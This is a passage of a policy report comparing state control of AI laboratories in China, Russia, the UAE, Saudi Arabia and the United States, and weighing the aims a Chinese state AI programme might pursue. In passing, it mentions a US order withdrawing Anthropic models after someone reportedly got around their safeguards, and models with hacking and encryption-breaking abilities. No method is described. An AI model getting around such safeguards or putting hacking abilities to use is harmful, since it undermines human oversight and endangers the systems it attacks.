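The open-weight releases since July are a first test of how these powers work in practice. The commerce ministry began talks in June on limiting foreign access to the best models, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. Reuters reported the talks on 7 July, and Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) found the matter still undecided on 22 July.

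Meanwhile, Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and published its weights on 27 July. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was just the kind of model officials had been discussing. Two days later, Xinhua (2026) praised it as part of a generation of open models that could help poorer countries catch up in AI. Moonshot may have had informal approval, but if officials objected, their objections did not prevent the release or the praise.

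Alibaba's decision in August is stronger evidence, because the commerce ministry had called the company in for the talks. Alibaba had been keeping its best Qwen models closed, but on 13 August it published the weights of a Qwen3.8 model with 2.4 trillion parameters, and DeepSeek released the official version of V4 Pro the same day (Lv 2026, *China’s AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals*). The talks evidently did not deter either company from releasing its flagship model.

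Developers became more cautious in the autumn. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, according to Wagner and Lindblad, while Moonshot and MiniMax held back some hacking abilities and DeepSeek adopted its risk policy. Companies that had discussed export rules with officials for months would have known the officials' concerns, so they may have acted partly to avoid stricter rules.

Beijing has good reasons to keep allowing open releases. By April 2026 people had downloaded Chinese open models more than 10 billion times, according to CGTN (2026). Yuyuan Tantian also argues that open weights help safety by letting many more researchers and governments look for dangers, since testing a leading model takes far fewer chips than the tens of thousands needed to train one. Open weights do allow wider testing, but publishing a model also gives it to people who want to misuse it.

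The opposing argument is partly about China's own weaknesses. Aqib of ChinaTalk points out that Chinese state-owned enterprises have notoriously poor cybersecurity and could be among the first victims of a publicly available model with strong hacking abilities. Trivium China (2026) noted that Xi's July speech praised openness but also called for new laws and systems to monitor risks, and thought that stronger controls on open releases might follow.

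Commercial pressure could also end open releases without any government order. Jordan, also of ChinaTalk, notes that Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot have no profitable chip business that would benefit from cheap models, and that Chinese developers have already started closing some models to make money. ERNIE 5.0, for instance, is closed. So a decline in open releases would not prove that Beijing had ordered it.

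By early December, the government was not publicly known to have stopped any leading developer from publishing a model. Wagner and Lindblad conclude that the October controls are "not the end of open weight". The state now has advance notice and a legal means of intervening, but nobody outside it knows how it would treat a developer that wanted to publish a model as dangerous as Mythos.

### Ministries and cities with different aims

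The government agencies that steer AI companies have different responsibilities. The commerce ministry has to stop valuable technology from leaking abroad, while the industry ministry wants factories to adopt AI, which is easier when good models are free. The internet regulator is mainly concerned with what chatbots tell the public. The planning agency promotes computing vouchers and blocks foreign takeovers.

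Local officials want visible achievements in favoured industries during their terms, because their promotion depends on them. *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* describes cities outbidding each other for AI companies with vouchers, investment funds and free offices. The central government encourages this competition. Provinces that want money from the national AI fund usually have to add some of their own, and they then need results to justify the spending.

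These incentives sometimes work against national policy. Hangzhou, home to DeepSeek and Alibaba, pays a company 1 million yuan for making a model open source, while in the summer of 2026 the commerce ministry was discussing whether foreigners should have access to the best of those models. The city of Beijing favours Chinese chips but pays 30 percent of the bill for foreign computing. National guidance, meanwhile, steers state-linked data centres away from Nvidia.

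Companies can use these disagreements. A developer can move to another city if it is offered poor terms, or cite the industry ministry's targets if it fears the commerce ministry. Officials also depend on the companies for technical advice. Lily of ChinaTalk warns that everyone with enough expertise to brief the government also has a stake in the outcome.

Not every Chinese subsidy or official statement is part of a single national programme. According to the American Affairs essay, the central government supports large language models, embodied AI and the spread of practical applications without choosing between them. A single programme would need one budget and somebody with the authority to cancel the losing projects. The present system wastes money on duplicate efforts, but it produces several competing laboratories, and a wrong decision in one city does not hold back the rest.

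The different parts of China's government can act together when the leadership cares enough. The government coordinates the national computing network centrally, and several ministries joined the Manus investigation within days. But preventing one sale is much simpler than running the research of half a dozen rival companies.

### How far the state controls private laboratories

China's leading private laboratories are mostly on the second rung of the ladder of state control, where the state steers them, and parts of the next two rungs are also in place.

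| Rung | Has China reached it for leading private laboratories? |
|---|---|
| 1. Funding | Yes, through state investors and computing vouchers, though private money is much larger |
| 2. Steering | Yes, through subsidies, state customers and informal guidance |
| 3. Inspection | Partly. Officials check public chatbots, but there is no known routine testing for dangerous abilities |
| 4. Control of access | Partly. The state can block foreign buyers and has proposed some export bans, but companies still publish leading models |
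| 5. Ownership or command | No, as far as public evidence shows |

China has not taken these steps in order. It can stop a foreigner from buying an AI company, which is a strong power over access, yet it apparently does not test every frontier model for the ability to hack. The Cairo Review predicts that Beijing will keep adding controls around the AI industry instead of absorbing it into the state, and the October proposal is consistent with that. Most of the new controls concern what leaves the country, so they would do little to stop a company from training a dangerous model or using it in China.

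The table describes the laboratories' ordinary work. It does not rule out a secret government project inside one of them.

The next step up in state control over the laboratories as a whole would be for the commerce ministry to refuse a licence for an open-weight model that its developer wanted to publish.

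## Russia, the Gulf monarchies and the United States compared

The US government has already gone further than that. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which stayed unavailable for nearly three weeks. Such an order in a market economy suggests that close ties between state and economy are not what produces state-run AI. If they were, the likely places for it besides China would be countries where the government owns much of the economy, such as Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). All three have state-owned AI developers, but none has produced a current frontier model, and the Gulf states are spending heavily on data centres for American companies.

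### Russia

Russia comes closest to the expected pattern. Its main AI developer is Sberbank, the country's largest bank, which makes the GigaChat family of models. *The Kremlin*, an article from the Indian think tank Gateway House, says the finance ministry owns half of the bank and describes the state as the main financier of Russian AI. Sberbank planned to invest 350 billion roubles (nearly $5 billion) in AI in 2026, according to Haberler's *Sber, 2027-2029 stratejisinde yapay zekaya öncelik vererek öncü rol hedefliyor* (2026).

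Russia adopted its first national AI strategy in 2019 and updated it in 2024. The strategy runs until 2030, according to HSE, a Moscow university. In November 2025 President Vladimir Putin called for a national task force to coordinate work on Russian models, and for data centres with small nuclear power stations nearby. *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force* (Bryanski, 2025) also reports his 2030 target for AI to contribute more than 11 trillion roubles ($137 billion) to national output. A year later Putin proposed a new version of the strategy to run until 2036, according to Vedomosti's *Путин предложил обновить Нацстратегию развития ИИ до 2036 года* (2026).

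Putin signed Russia's first AI law on 26 July 2026. The Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* describes the two categories of model that the law privileges, both limited to models with at least a billion parameters. A "sovereign" model must stay under a Russian developer's control throughout its life and be fully reproducible. A "national" model may include foreign open-source parts. Both must run in Russian-owned data centres inside Russia, and officials check whether they comply with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". Pozychanyuk, in *Russia’s place in the AI race*, sums up the message to developers as "if you want to prosper, work with the state".

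Few Russian models would qualify as sovereign. The newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe tested five of the best known and concluded that four, including the internet company Yandex's, were built on Alibaba's Qwen. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) reports that the exception was Sberbank's GigaChat, although its developers said DeepSeek's V3 had inspired it. A source told the Russian outlet RBC that Sberbank's model met the criteria for sovereignty, according to Meduza (2026).

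The latest flagship, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, has 432 billion parameters. Sberbank compares it with the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 on 15 tests on its public page, *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*. GigaChat averages 60.1 and DeepSeek 61.0. GigaChat is slightly better at answering factual questions in Russian, but scores 13.5 to DeepSeek's 29.2 on Terminal-Bench 2, which tests whether a model can carry out tasks through a computer's command line. DeepSeek had already released newer models when Sberbank made this comparison. Novaya Gazeta's testers were less impressed and found that GigaChat failed some fairly basic tasks.

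Anton Frolov, who runs Sberbank's work on generative AI, told the state news site Vesti (2026) in October that Russia was about six months behind Chinese models and perhaps 12 behind the best American ones. He blamed a lack of advanced chips. His estimate may be generous, since he works for the developer. Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, gave the same six-month figure in September and feared that the lag would persist. He explained, according to the radio station Govorit Moskva (2026), that the winners are now those who can run many experiments in parallel, which takes a great deal of computing power.

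Russia has very little computing power for AI. In 2024 its imports of AI-related chips were 84 percent lower than before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by the Atlantic Council, though these omit some shipments through third countries. Unofficial imports have fallen from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026. All of Russia's data centres together have a capacity of 1.2 to 1.7 gigawatts, while xAI's campus near Memphis alone operates at 1.3 gigawatts. bne IntelliNews puts the combined AI hardware budget of all Russian companies at $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion, compared with at least $635 billion in planned capital spending by four American companies in 2026. Sberbank has been looking for Chinese chips, but Chinese suppliers serve domestic customers first.

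In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, the economist Kiselev (2026) argues that the deeper problem is political. He thinks technology stagnates wherever a small circle holds all the power, because courts don't protect entrepreneurs from the elite. He points to Nebius, a company the founder of Yandex set up in the Netherlands, which won a multibillion-dollar contract to supply Microsoft with AI computing. But Nebius can also buy chips that Russian companies cannot, so its success fits Gref's explanation too. China is a bigger problem for Kiselev's argument, because the Communist Party also concentrates power and Chinese companies are near the frontier.

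His argument does help explain why the state leads AI development in Russia. A country that drives out its entrepreneurs may end up with a state-led programme because few others are left to build one. Over 100,000 technology professionals have left Russia since 2022, according to Gateway House. Oleg Tinkov founded the bank now called T-Bank, which makes one of the models based on Qwen. He criticised the war and says the government then pressured him into selling his 35 percent stake.

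Putin's stated aims are mostly defensive. In a speech on 26 November 2026, he said Russia must not end up in a situation where someone "presses a button" and everything stops working. He also warned that models trained on foreign values pass them on to millions of users. Sputnik, a state news agency, reports in *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026) that he doubted whether the huge sums going into the most advanced models would pay off. Public speeches are weak evidence of secret plans, but Russia cannot make a serious attempt to build frontier models without more chips.

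Moscow also wants influence abroad. According to the Atlantic Council, a Sberbank executive told Reuters in June that the bank was courting governments in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania that lacked the money to develop AI themselves. He admitted that the first systems might be slower and less advanced than the best foreign ones. In another interview with Vesti, Frolov called open models an instrument of influence and compared the difficulty of creating one to that of a nuclear or space programme. Sberbank publishes its designs, but so far few people seem to want them. The page for GigaChat 3.5 Ultra showed only 1,308 downloads in a month.

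### The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The Gulf monarchies have plenty of money and, unlike Russia, can buy American chips when the US government allows it. The UAE tried early to build its own models. In September 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre of the Abu Dhabi government, published Falcon 180B, then one of the world's largest open-weight models, trained on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips in Amazon's cloud. The Falcon models of the next two years were much smaller, as the cost of keeping up with the most advanced models rose.

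Abu Dhabi has since put far more money into data centres and shares in American companies. G42, its main AI company, has state and private investors, and its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser. In 2024 G42 and Mubadala, a state investment fund, founded MGX, which has invested in OpenAI and xAI. G42 also plans one of the world's largest data-centre hubs in the UAE. The hub's first phase, Stargate UAE, was due to open in 2026, according to SceneNow.

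Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund launched Humain, the kingdom's state-owned AI developer, in May 2025. The state oil company Aramco has since acquired 49 percent, and the fund has kept the rest. Abdel Azim (2026), in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*, reports that Humain plans to have 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2030. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, that capacity would cost about $114 billion, more than 40 times the $2.6 billion in cash that Aramco is contributing.

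Even the Saudi state does not intend to pay for all this. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the Public Investment Fund has told its companies to rely less on its money, and that Humain is looking for outside investors. Humain's chief executive hopes to list the company in Riyadh and New York by 2029. A government that wanted to keep a secret military capability in the company would probably not offer its shares to the American public.

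Much of the planned capacity is for American customers. Humain agreed in November 2025 to build a 500-megawatt data centre for xAI. In October 2026 it announced another 84 megawatts, 50 of them for an unnamed US customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Humain also invested $3 billion in xAI, and Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN invests $3 billion in xAI Series E round* reports that the stake became SpaceX shares after the two companies merged. The Saudi state can profit from this minority stake, but the stake does not let it decide what xAI trains. Humain develops its own models but has also agreed to deploy xAI's Grok across Saudi Arabia.

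The Gulf programmes depend on Washington's permission to buy American chips. During a visit to Riyadh in May 2025, President Trump gave Humain and G42 more access to them. Saudi Arabia had already promised to invest $600 billion in the United States, and Trump was asking for another $400 billion, Fortune (2025) reported. Doubts about chip exports still delayed xAI's Saudi data centre project for a time, according to a New York Times report cited in Capital Brief's *Musk’s xAI to build 500MW data centre in Saudi data with Nvidia*.

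In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised exports equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for Humain and G42. Even if each chip did the work of four H100s, 35,000 would provide less than a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity. That week, Humain announced plans with Nvidia and Amazon to install 150,000 Nvidia chips in Riyadh. The department made the exports conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged it to publish those requirements. The US government can therefore limit how far these state-owned companies progress, regardless of their owners' aims.

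The Gulf monarchies mainly want a source of income after oil. Humain wants to supply 6 percent of the world's AI computing power by 2034, which would make Saudi Arabia the third-largest provider after the United States and China, according to Fortune (2025). Investments in American laboratories and data centres also give both monarchies some influence in Washington. They may also hope for protection, since the United States would have more reason to defend a country where its companies run their models. The Middle East Institute argues that the United States needs capacity in the Gulf to stay ahead of China, so the dependence is partly mutual.

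### The United States

The best-known official proposal for a state AI programme is in the 2024 report of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes this recommendation as an example of the view that a country should try to build AGI before its rivals. But the commission wanted the government to give long-term contracts to leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, so private firms would have done much of the work.

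A year later the government started the Genesis Mission, which some have called an "AI Manhattan Project". The Department of Energy leads it. Its platform is meant to combine the government's supercomputers with federal scientific data, the largest such collection in the world, to train models and create agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The department had 60 days to identify 20 scientific and technological challenges and 270 days to show that the platform worked. The Star lists six priority fields:

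- advanced manufacturing
- biotechnology
- critical materials
- nuclear fission and fusion
- quantum information science
- semiconductors and microelectronics

Genesis counts as a state-run programme because the government sets its goals and controls its data and machines, but it did not bring OpenAI or Anthropic under government command. It resembles the scientific work of China's state laboratories more than a race to AGI. Rivalry was still part of the reason for it, as President Trump said it would further "America’s technological dominance".

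The government's relationship with those companies changed in 2026. Anthropic had already put its model Claude into classified systems, but refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting such limits. The Cairo Review sees this as the kind of dispute that makes nationalisation plausible, because a state that depends on a model will not want its maker to have a veto over how it is used. Anthropic also had engineers working inside the National Security Agency on cyber operations against China. The essay finds no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories are deeply involved with China's military industry, so on this measure American firms may be closer to their state than Chinese laboratories are to theirs.

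The White House withdrew a first version of its executive order on early access to frontier models in late May, then issued the order in early June. Developers can voluntarily let the government test a model for up to 30 days before release, under confidentiality rules. The order rejects compulsory licensing, but several AI executives reportedly believed the government expected early access and regular consultation before major launches.

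Within days, officials went beyond voluntary testing. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally keep technology from foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. One was Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. According to The Cairo Review, the government believed someone had found a way around its safeguards, but gave no details. Amazon's cloud business had reportedly warned officials. Anthropic said the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. Both models were available again on 1 July.

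The company and the government openly disagreed about a release, and the government won, at least for a time. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis on the legal website Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result a licensing system in practice. The system remains improvised, and the Cairo Review could not identify a single body with clear authority over Fable 5. It describes cloud companies, laboratories, intelligence agencies and the White House working out the decision as they went.

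Government ownership has also become more respectable. In early June, Trump expressed interest in public stakes in leading laboratories, and his administration already owned part of the chipmaker Intel. Pozychanyuk writes that OpenAI was seeking White House support in return for a 5 percent stake. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence. The Cairo Review interprets this as contingency planning and expects the laboratories to become more like defence contractors.

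On 4 October, the Washington Examiner reported, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The choice of an intelligence chief suggests that security will be a large part of its work. The government now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, and a task force is different from a laboratory, so the announcement is weak evidence of a national project to build superintelligence. Putin's 2025 call for a national task force is similarly weak evidence of a single state programme.

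### Comparing the four cases

In each case, the state owns or commands an AI programme, which is the highest level of state control. The cases differ in how important that programme is and in what the government does with private developers.

| | Programmes under state ownership or command (rung 5) | Control over private developers | Source of the best models |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | State laboratories, mostly working on science or new methods | Steering (2), with parts of inspection (3) and control of access (4) | Private companies, close behind the frontier |
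| Russia | Sberbank's GigaChat | Steering (2), with checks on political values | Sberbank, well behind the frontier |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | The Technology Innovation Institute and Humain | Less important, because state-backed companies dominate | Largely American companies |
| United States | The Genesis Mission | Mostly voluntary inspection (3), and control of access (4) in June 2026 | Private companies at the frontier |

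The structure of a country's economy explains fairly well who owns its AI developers. In Russia and the Gulf, the state and companies close to it have most of the money, so they pay for AI as they do for other large projects. China fits this pattern less well, because the party-state has the means to own its leading laboratories but has mostly left them as they began, as private companies with private investors. Close ties between state and economy therefore make state ownership easier but not inevitable. The availability of private money and talent seems to matter at least as much.

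Economic structure does not explain who controls the release of models. In 2023 the American government asked developers for test results, and in June 2026 it made one withdraw its models. The economy had changed little in between, but the models had become better at hacking. Beijing also began discussing limits on foreign access in the summer of 2026, after Mythos had shown what a model with that ability could do and as Chinese models were catching up.

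Fear of a rival is harder to separate from capability, because a model that can hack is most alarming when an enemy might use it, but the order of events in the United States helps somewhat. The commission was already worried about China in 2024, but the government did not take command of the laboratories in response to its proposed crash programme. The government began to restrict particular models only after they became dangerous. Rivalry seems to have created support for spending, while capability gave officials a reason to intervene with particular companies.

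The Cairo Review lists four events that could push Washington towards tighter control of AI: a model that crosses a recognised danger threshold, a major advance that officials discover too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. Only the geopolitical shock is mainly about a rival.

Rivalry explains less about the Gulf, where Saudi Arabia and the UAE are building data centres for a stronger partner they have little prospect of overtaking. Russia fears foreign powers, but its immediate concern is being cut off from their technology. Neither case shows that a state-owned developer will pursue decisive advantage, since a government can also own one for income, censorship or a reliable chatbot.

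Four cases cannot settle the question, and Russia and the Gulf states have not had to decide what to do with a dangerous model of their own. China may be the next test. MiniMax's M4 broke encryption schemes in the company's tests, so Chinese developers now seem to face the kind of decision Anthropic faced with Mythos. If capability is the main reason for government control, Beijing should soon want a formal say over such models, including those their developers do not plan to export.

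## The aims a Chinese state programme would pursue

A Chinese state AI programme could have five aims, according to official documents and outside analysts: economic growth as the population ages, independence from foreign technology, military strength, the security of party rule, and being first to AGI or superintelligence. Only the last requires China to have the best model in the world. For most of the others, a slightly weaker model would do, as long as enough people use it and no foreign government can switch it off.

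Most of the documentary evidence comes from three texts. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) and, in August 2025, the AI Plus policy, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). In March 2026, the national legislature approved the *15th Five Year Plan* (2026), which runs to 2030. These texts list many aims but seldom rank them, so officials' conduct is better evidence of the state's priorities, especially where they compromised one aim to advance another.

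### Growth and an ageing population

In 2017 the State Council described AI as a new engine of economic development and named population ageing as one of the country's serious challenges. It wanted wearable health monitors, home-care equipment and electronic companions for the elderly. Its targets for the size of the core AI industry were 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030, and it wanted related industries to reach 10 trillion yuan by 2030.

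China has kept its 2017 economic goal for AI even though the technology has changed. In March 2026 the head of the state planning agency projected that AI-related output would exceed 10 trillion yuan by 2030, according to AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). The 2017 goal used the same figure, although the two may not count the same industries.

The need for growth has become more pressing since 2017. In *Inside China's mind on AI*, VandeHei (2026) notes that the population has shrunk for four years in a row and that China has nearly as many people over 60 as the United States has people. But youth unemployment is about 19 percent, and software that replaces retiring workers can also replace the young people who might have taken their jobs. VandeHei thinks the Chinese leadership is not very worried about white-collar job losses. The five-year plan suggests otherwise,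 since it covers employment in several sections and calls for officials to monitor AI's effect on the labour market.

The best-known AI Plus targets are for the uptake of "smart terminal devices" and AI agents to reach 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The State Council also called for deep integration of AI with six key fields, such as industry and public services, by 2027, but gave no percentage for it. VandeHei instead describes the 2030 goal as integrating AI across 90 percent of the economy, and other accounts apply the percentages to the six fields.

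These devices include AI-powered phones and computers, connected cars, robots, smart home appliances and wearables. The target sentence does not specify whether the percentage refers to people, households or companies. China could make much of the progress towards the target as people replace their old phones, with little change in how factories work. A high percentage would therefore be weak evidence that AI had transformed the economy, and no evidence about who has the most capable model. Surveys already conflict on whether China or the United States is ahead in using AI, according to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*.

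A government that mainly wants growth has good reason to leave research to companies and to keep models cheap. The AI Plus drafters encouraged universities to give students course credit for contributing to open-source projects. Ben Murphy of CSET points out in DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of short expert commentaries, that the five-year plan would give leading companies more freedom to choose their technical methods and partners on state-funded projects. His explanation is that too many Chinese discoveries happen in state universities and institutes that have little contact with the market. A planner who saw this as the problem would be unlikely to move the best AI companies into a state laboratory.

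### Independence from foreign technology

The 2017 AI plan admitted that China lacked major original results in AI theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. The United States has since restricted China's access to advanced chips, and the language of Chinese plans has become much more urgent. The new five-year plan promises "unconventional measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in a list of technologies that starts with integrated circuits and includes machine tools and basic software. Paul Triolo, another DigiChina contributor, observes that the previous five-year plan treated chips mainly as part of industrial modernisation, while the new one is about keeping control of critical technology under foreign pressure.

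Officials have backed this with financial incentives. Charles Sun of Yale writes in the same collection that the finance ministry has proposed giving domestic products a 20 percent price advantage when government buyers compare bids. Energy subsidies have reportedly halved electricity costs for some data centres that install Chinese AI processors. Z.ai adapted its models to Chinese chips before the plan was final because public-sector customers had come to expect it.

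Independence from foreign chips slows AI development. Engineers who move to less capable chips spend time rewriting software, and may train a smaller model than they could have on Nvidia's. Chinese leaders have nonetheless pressed AI laboratories to use domestic hardware, according to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026). If reaching AGI first were their overriding aim, they would more likely let every laboratory use the best chips it could get.

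The pressure to buy Chinese chips is good evidence against an attempt to reach AGI in the next year or two, but it fits a slower and more self-sufficient attempt quite well. A government expecting a long contest might accept slower progress now to avoid being cut off later, when the contest mattered more. Private laboratories also still buy Nvidia chips when they can, so Beijing has not forced them to rely on Chinese chips alone.

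### Military strength

The 2017 plan has a section on "military-civilian integration", which means sharing technology and people between civilian research and the armed forces. The State Council wanted AI to support command decisions, war games and defence equipment, and encouraged civilian scientists to work on defence projects.

Chinese military writers use the term "intelligentised" warfare for war in which AI helps to run reconnaissance, command and weapons. In their account it follows mechanised warfare, which depended on tanks, ships and aircraft, and "informatised" warfare, which depends on sensors and networks. The government's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as on the horizon, so official doctrine treated it as the next stage of war.

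In April 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article in Qiushi, the party's main theoretical journal. He listed the great-power technology contest as one of six threats to China, according to Trivium China's *China’s spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026), which suggests that the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran had alarmed Beijing. MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026) highlights his warning about military AI. In September he added that algorithms increasingly help determine how accurate and effective strikes are, and might influence who wins a battle.

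The Chinese military's AI purchases have been more ordinary than its doctrine. The CSET study *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) examined 343 AI-related contracts from more than 66,000 procurement records that Chinese military units and state defence companies published in 2020. The contracts were for products such as autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis tools, software that predicts equipment failures, and automatic target recognition. The study estimated that the military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Most of the suppliers were private technology companies, not state-owned arms makers.

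These records predate the present generation of AI models and omit secret purchases, so they cannot show what the military wants from a frontier model now. But they do show what an army tends to buy. A drone needs a small, dependable program that can recognise a vehicle while an enemy jams the drone's radio link. An AGI in a distant data centre would not be much help. The military can order many such products separately from private firms. Hacking is the main exception, because a better general model directly improves the military's ability to attack.

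None of the six fields in AI Plus is military, although the text includes a phrase about using AI in "maintaining and shaping national security". We can infer little from the omission, since the armed forces would not announce their plans in a cabinet policy on phones, farms and hospitals.

### The security of party rule

Chen's ministry is responsible for protecting the party's rule as well as for foreign intelligence. In September 2026 he published a second article, in a magazine run by the internet regulator. He wrote that more than 500 million people in China had used AI products by June, and that hostile forces were using generated text and automated accounts to spread political rumours cheaply and on a large scale. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) quotes his conclusion that this was a direct threat to "political, institutional and ideological security".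 He also warned that foreign intelligence agencies were using AI to collect Chinese data, and that some Chinese users were entering sensitive information into foreign AI products.

Chen wanted stricter security reviews, better coordination between government departments and a platform to monitor AI risks. He also wanted laws covering AI research as well as its use. Such laws could change a lot, because the present registration rules let companies train models they do not offer to the public. If the laws required companies to report training or seek permission for it, officials could stop a model before it was trained.

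In Cowhig's (2026) translation, he endorses developing AI by mobilising resources nationwide, with self-reliance and an emphasis on applications. He treats innovation as the driving force and security as the "baseline requirement", and also calls for more research on chips and software.

The party has also long seen AI as a way to protect its rule. The 2017 drafters hoped that AI would detect changes in "group cognition" and psychology early enough for officials to respond, and expected it to be irreplaceable in maintaining social stability. Chen wants to modernise his ministry with AI and real-time surveillance, according to StratNews Global's *China's Intelligence Chief Outlines Hardline Five-Year Security Plan*.

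A government with these fears may well want control more than speed. If China's models are six months behind an American one, it loses some sales and influence. If a popular model helped people to organise against the party, or convincingly answered questions that censors had spent decades suppressing, the leaders could lose far more. More capable agents are also harder to check, because they take actions as well as give answers, and inspectors cannot test every situation they will meet. A private laboratory that reached AGI would hold a kind of power that the party did not have, so the party would have more reason to restrain a successful company than a mediocre one.

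Fear can also be a reason to develop AI faster. Chen warned that some countries could already use AI to find weaknesses in critical computer systems and carry out sophisticated attacks. A leader who worried more about those countries than about domestic unrest would want Chinese models to catch up quickly. So far Beijing has not often had to choose between political control and speed. Chinese companies have stayed close to the frontier even though public chatbots have been subject to political checks since 2023.

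Chen also does not speak for the whole government. Security ministers everywhere stress threats, and new monitoring systems and reviews would give his ministry more to do. StratNews Global inferred from another of his articles that security would take priority over the economy in the new five-year plan. But his April article, *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development* (2026), describes the party's principle, in translation, as "coordinating development and security", which puts neither above the other.

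### The dispute over "general" AI

The evidence that China wants to be first to AGI depends heavily on a few words in the five-year plan. The drafters encouraged work on agents, robots and other kinds of AI, then wrote 探索通用人工智能发展路径. An online forum post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, translates this as "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Johanna Costigan, writing for DigiChina, uses "general-purpose AI". Triolo and AI Safety in China use "AGI", though AI Safety in China warns that the Chinese term need not have the same connotations.

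Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, makes the most detailed case that Beijing is serious about AGI. His article for the Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, appeared before the plan and traces the idea through earlier policy. He begins with the 2017 plan's research goals and a 2018 speech in which Xi urged scientists to explore AI's uncharted territory. In 2020 BIGAI opened with state support. Beijing's city government published measures for general AI in 2023, other local governments followed, and in April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, to gain the advantage in AI. Johnson concludes that adoption and frontier research are two parts of one strategy, in which adoption pays for the research and makes it popular, and the research frees China from dependence on others.

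CSET's work on the state projects at BIGAI and in Wuhan supports part of this. The 2017 drafters also wanted systems whose learning and reflection would "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". The five-year plan includes a "brain-inspired general intelligence system", but under brain research. Its AI priorities cover chips, software, model design, interpretability and data.

Parts of Johnson's argument depend on his translations. He translates a phrase in the 2017 plan as "general artificial intelligence", while DigiChina's translators wrote "common AI". He later writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the term by name. He also quotes Xi as telling the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity", but elsewhere translates the same Chinese words as "gaining the upper hand". The Chinese phrase is about moving early, and "decisive" is Johnson's addition, so the quotation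 could easily mislead a reader looking for evidence that Xi wants a decisive advantage.

Some of Johnson's local examples fit general-purpose AI better than AGI. Inner Mongolia and Anhui held contests for *applications* of general AI in 2023, and the one in Anhui drew more than 300 teams. AGI does not yet exist, so the organisers must have meant general-purpose AI. Officials also use the same adjective, *tongyong*, to distinguish general-purpose models from those made for one industry. Some of the AI Plus goals that Johnson describes as a benchmark for "applied AGI" are targets that people can meet by buying phones.

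But "general-purpose AI" does not fit the five-year plan's clause perfectly either, because general-purpose chatbots were on sale throughout China by 2026 and there was little need to explore paths towards them. The drafters probably meant something more general than existing AI, whether or not they imagined a machine equal to people. Their choice of verb is the better clue to how much they wanted it, since they promised unconventional measures and decisive breakthroughs for chips but only exploration for general AI.

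Most specialists who have commented on the plan think it puts adoption first. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher, told a US House committee in April that achieving AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. The Wire China reports that most of the government's influential advisers doubt that AGI is imminent or that present methods alone will produce it. Costigan notes that the government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for a single year, does not mention AGI. She infers that officials consider AGI worth researching over the long term but not urgent.

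Companies are more ambitious. Alibaba's chief executive, for instance, has said that the ultimate goal is artificial superintelligence. Johnson counts such statements as signs of what the party-state wants, whereas Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* separates the companies' aims from the policymakers'. That separation seems right for firms whose researchers chose their goals without state direction. The government may still benefit from a private pursuit of AGI that it neither ordered nor paid for, and by tolerating that pursuit it keeps the option of taking over later.

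Counts of AI mentions in the plan are inconclusive. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, also writing in DigiChina, finds 52, up from six in the previous plan, while AI Safety in China counts 30. The Caixin commentary *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) nevertheless calls the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued".

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

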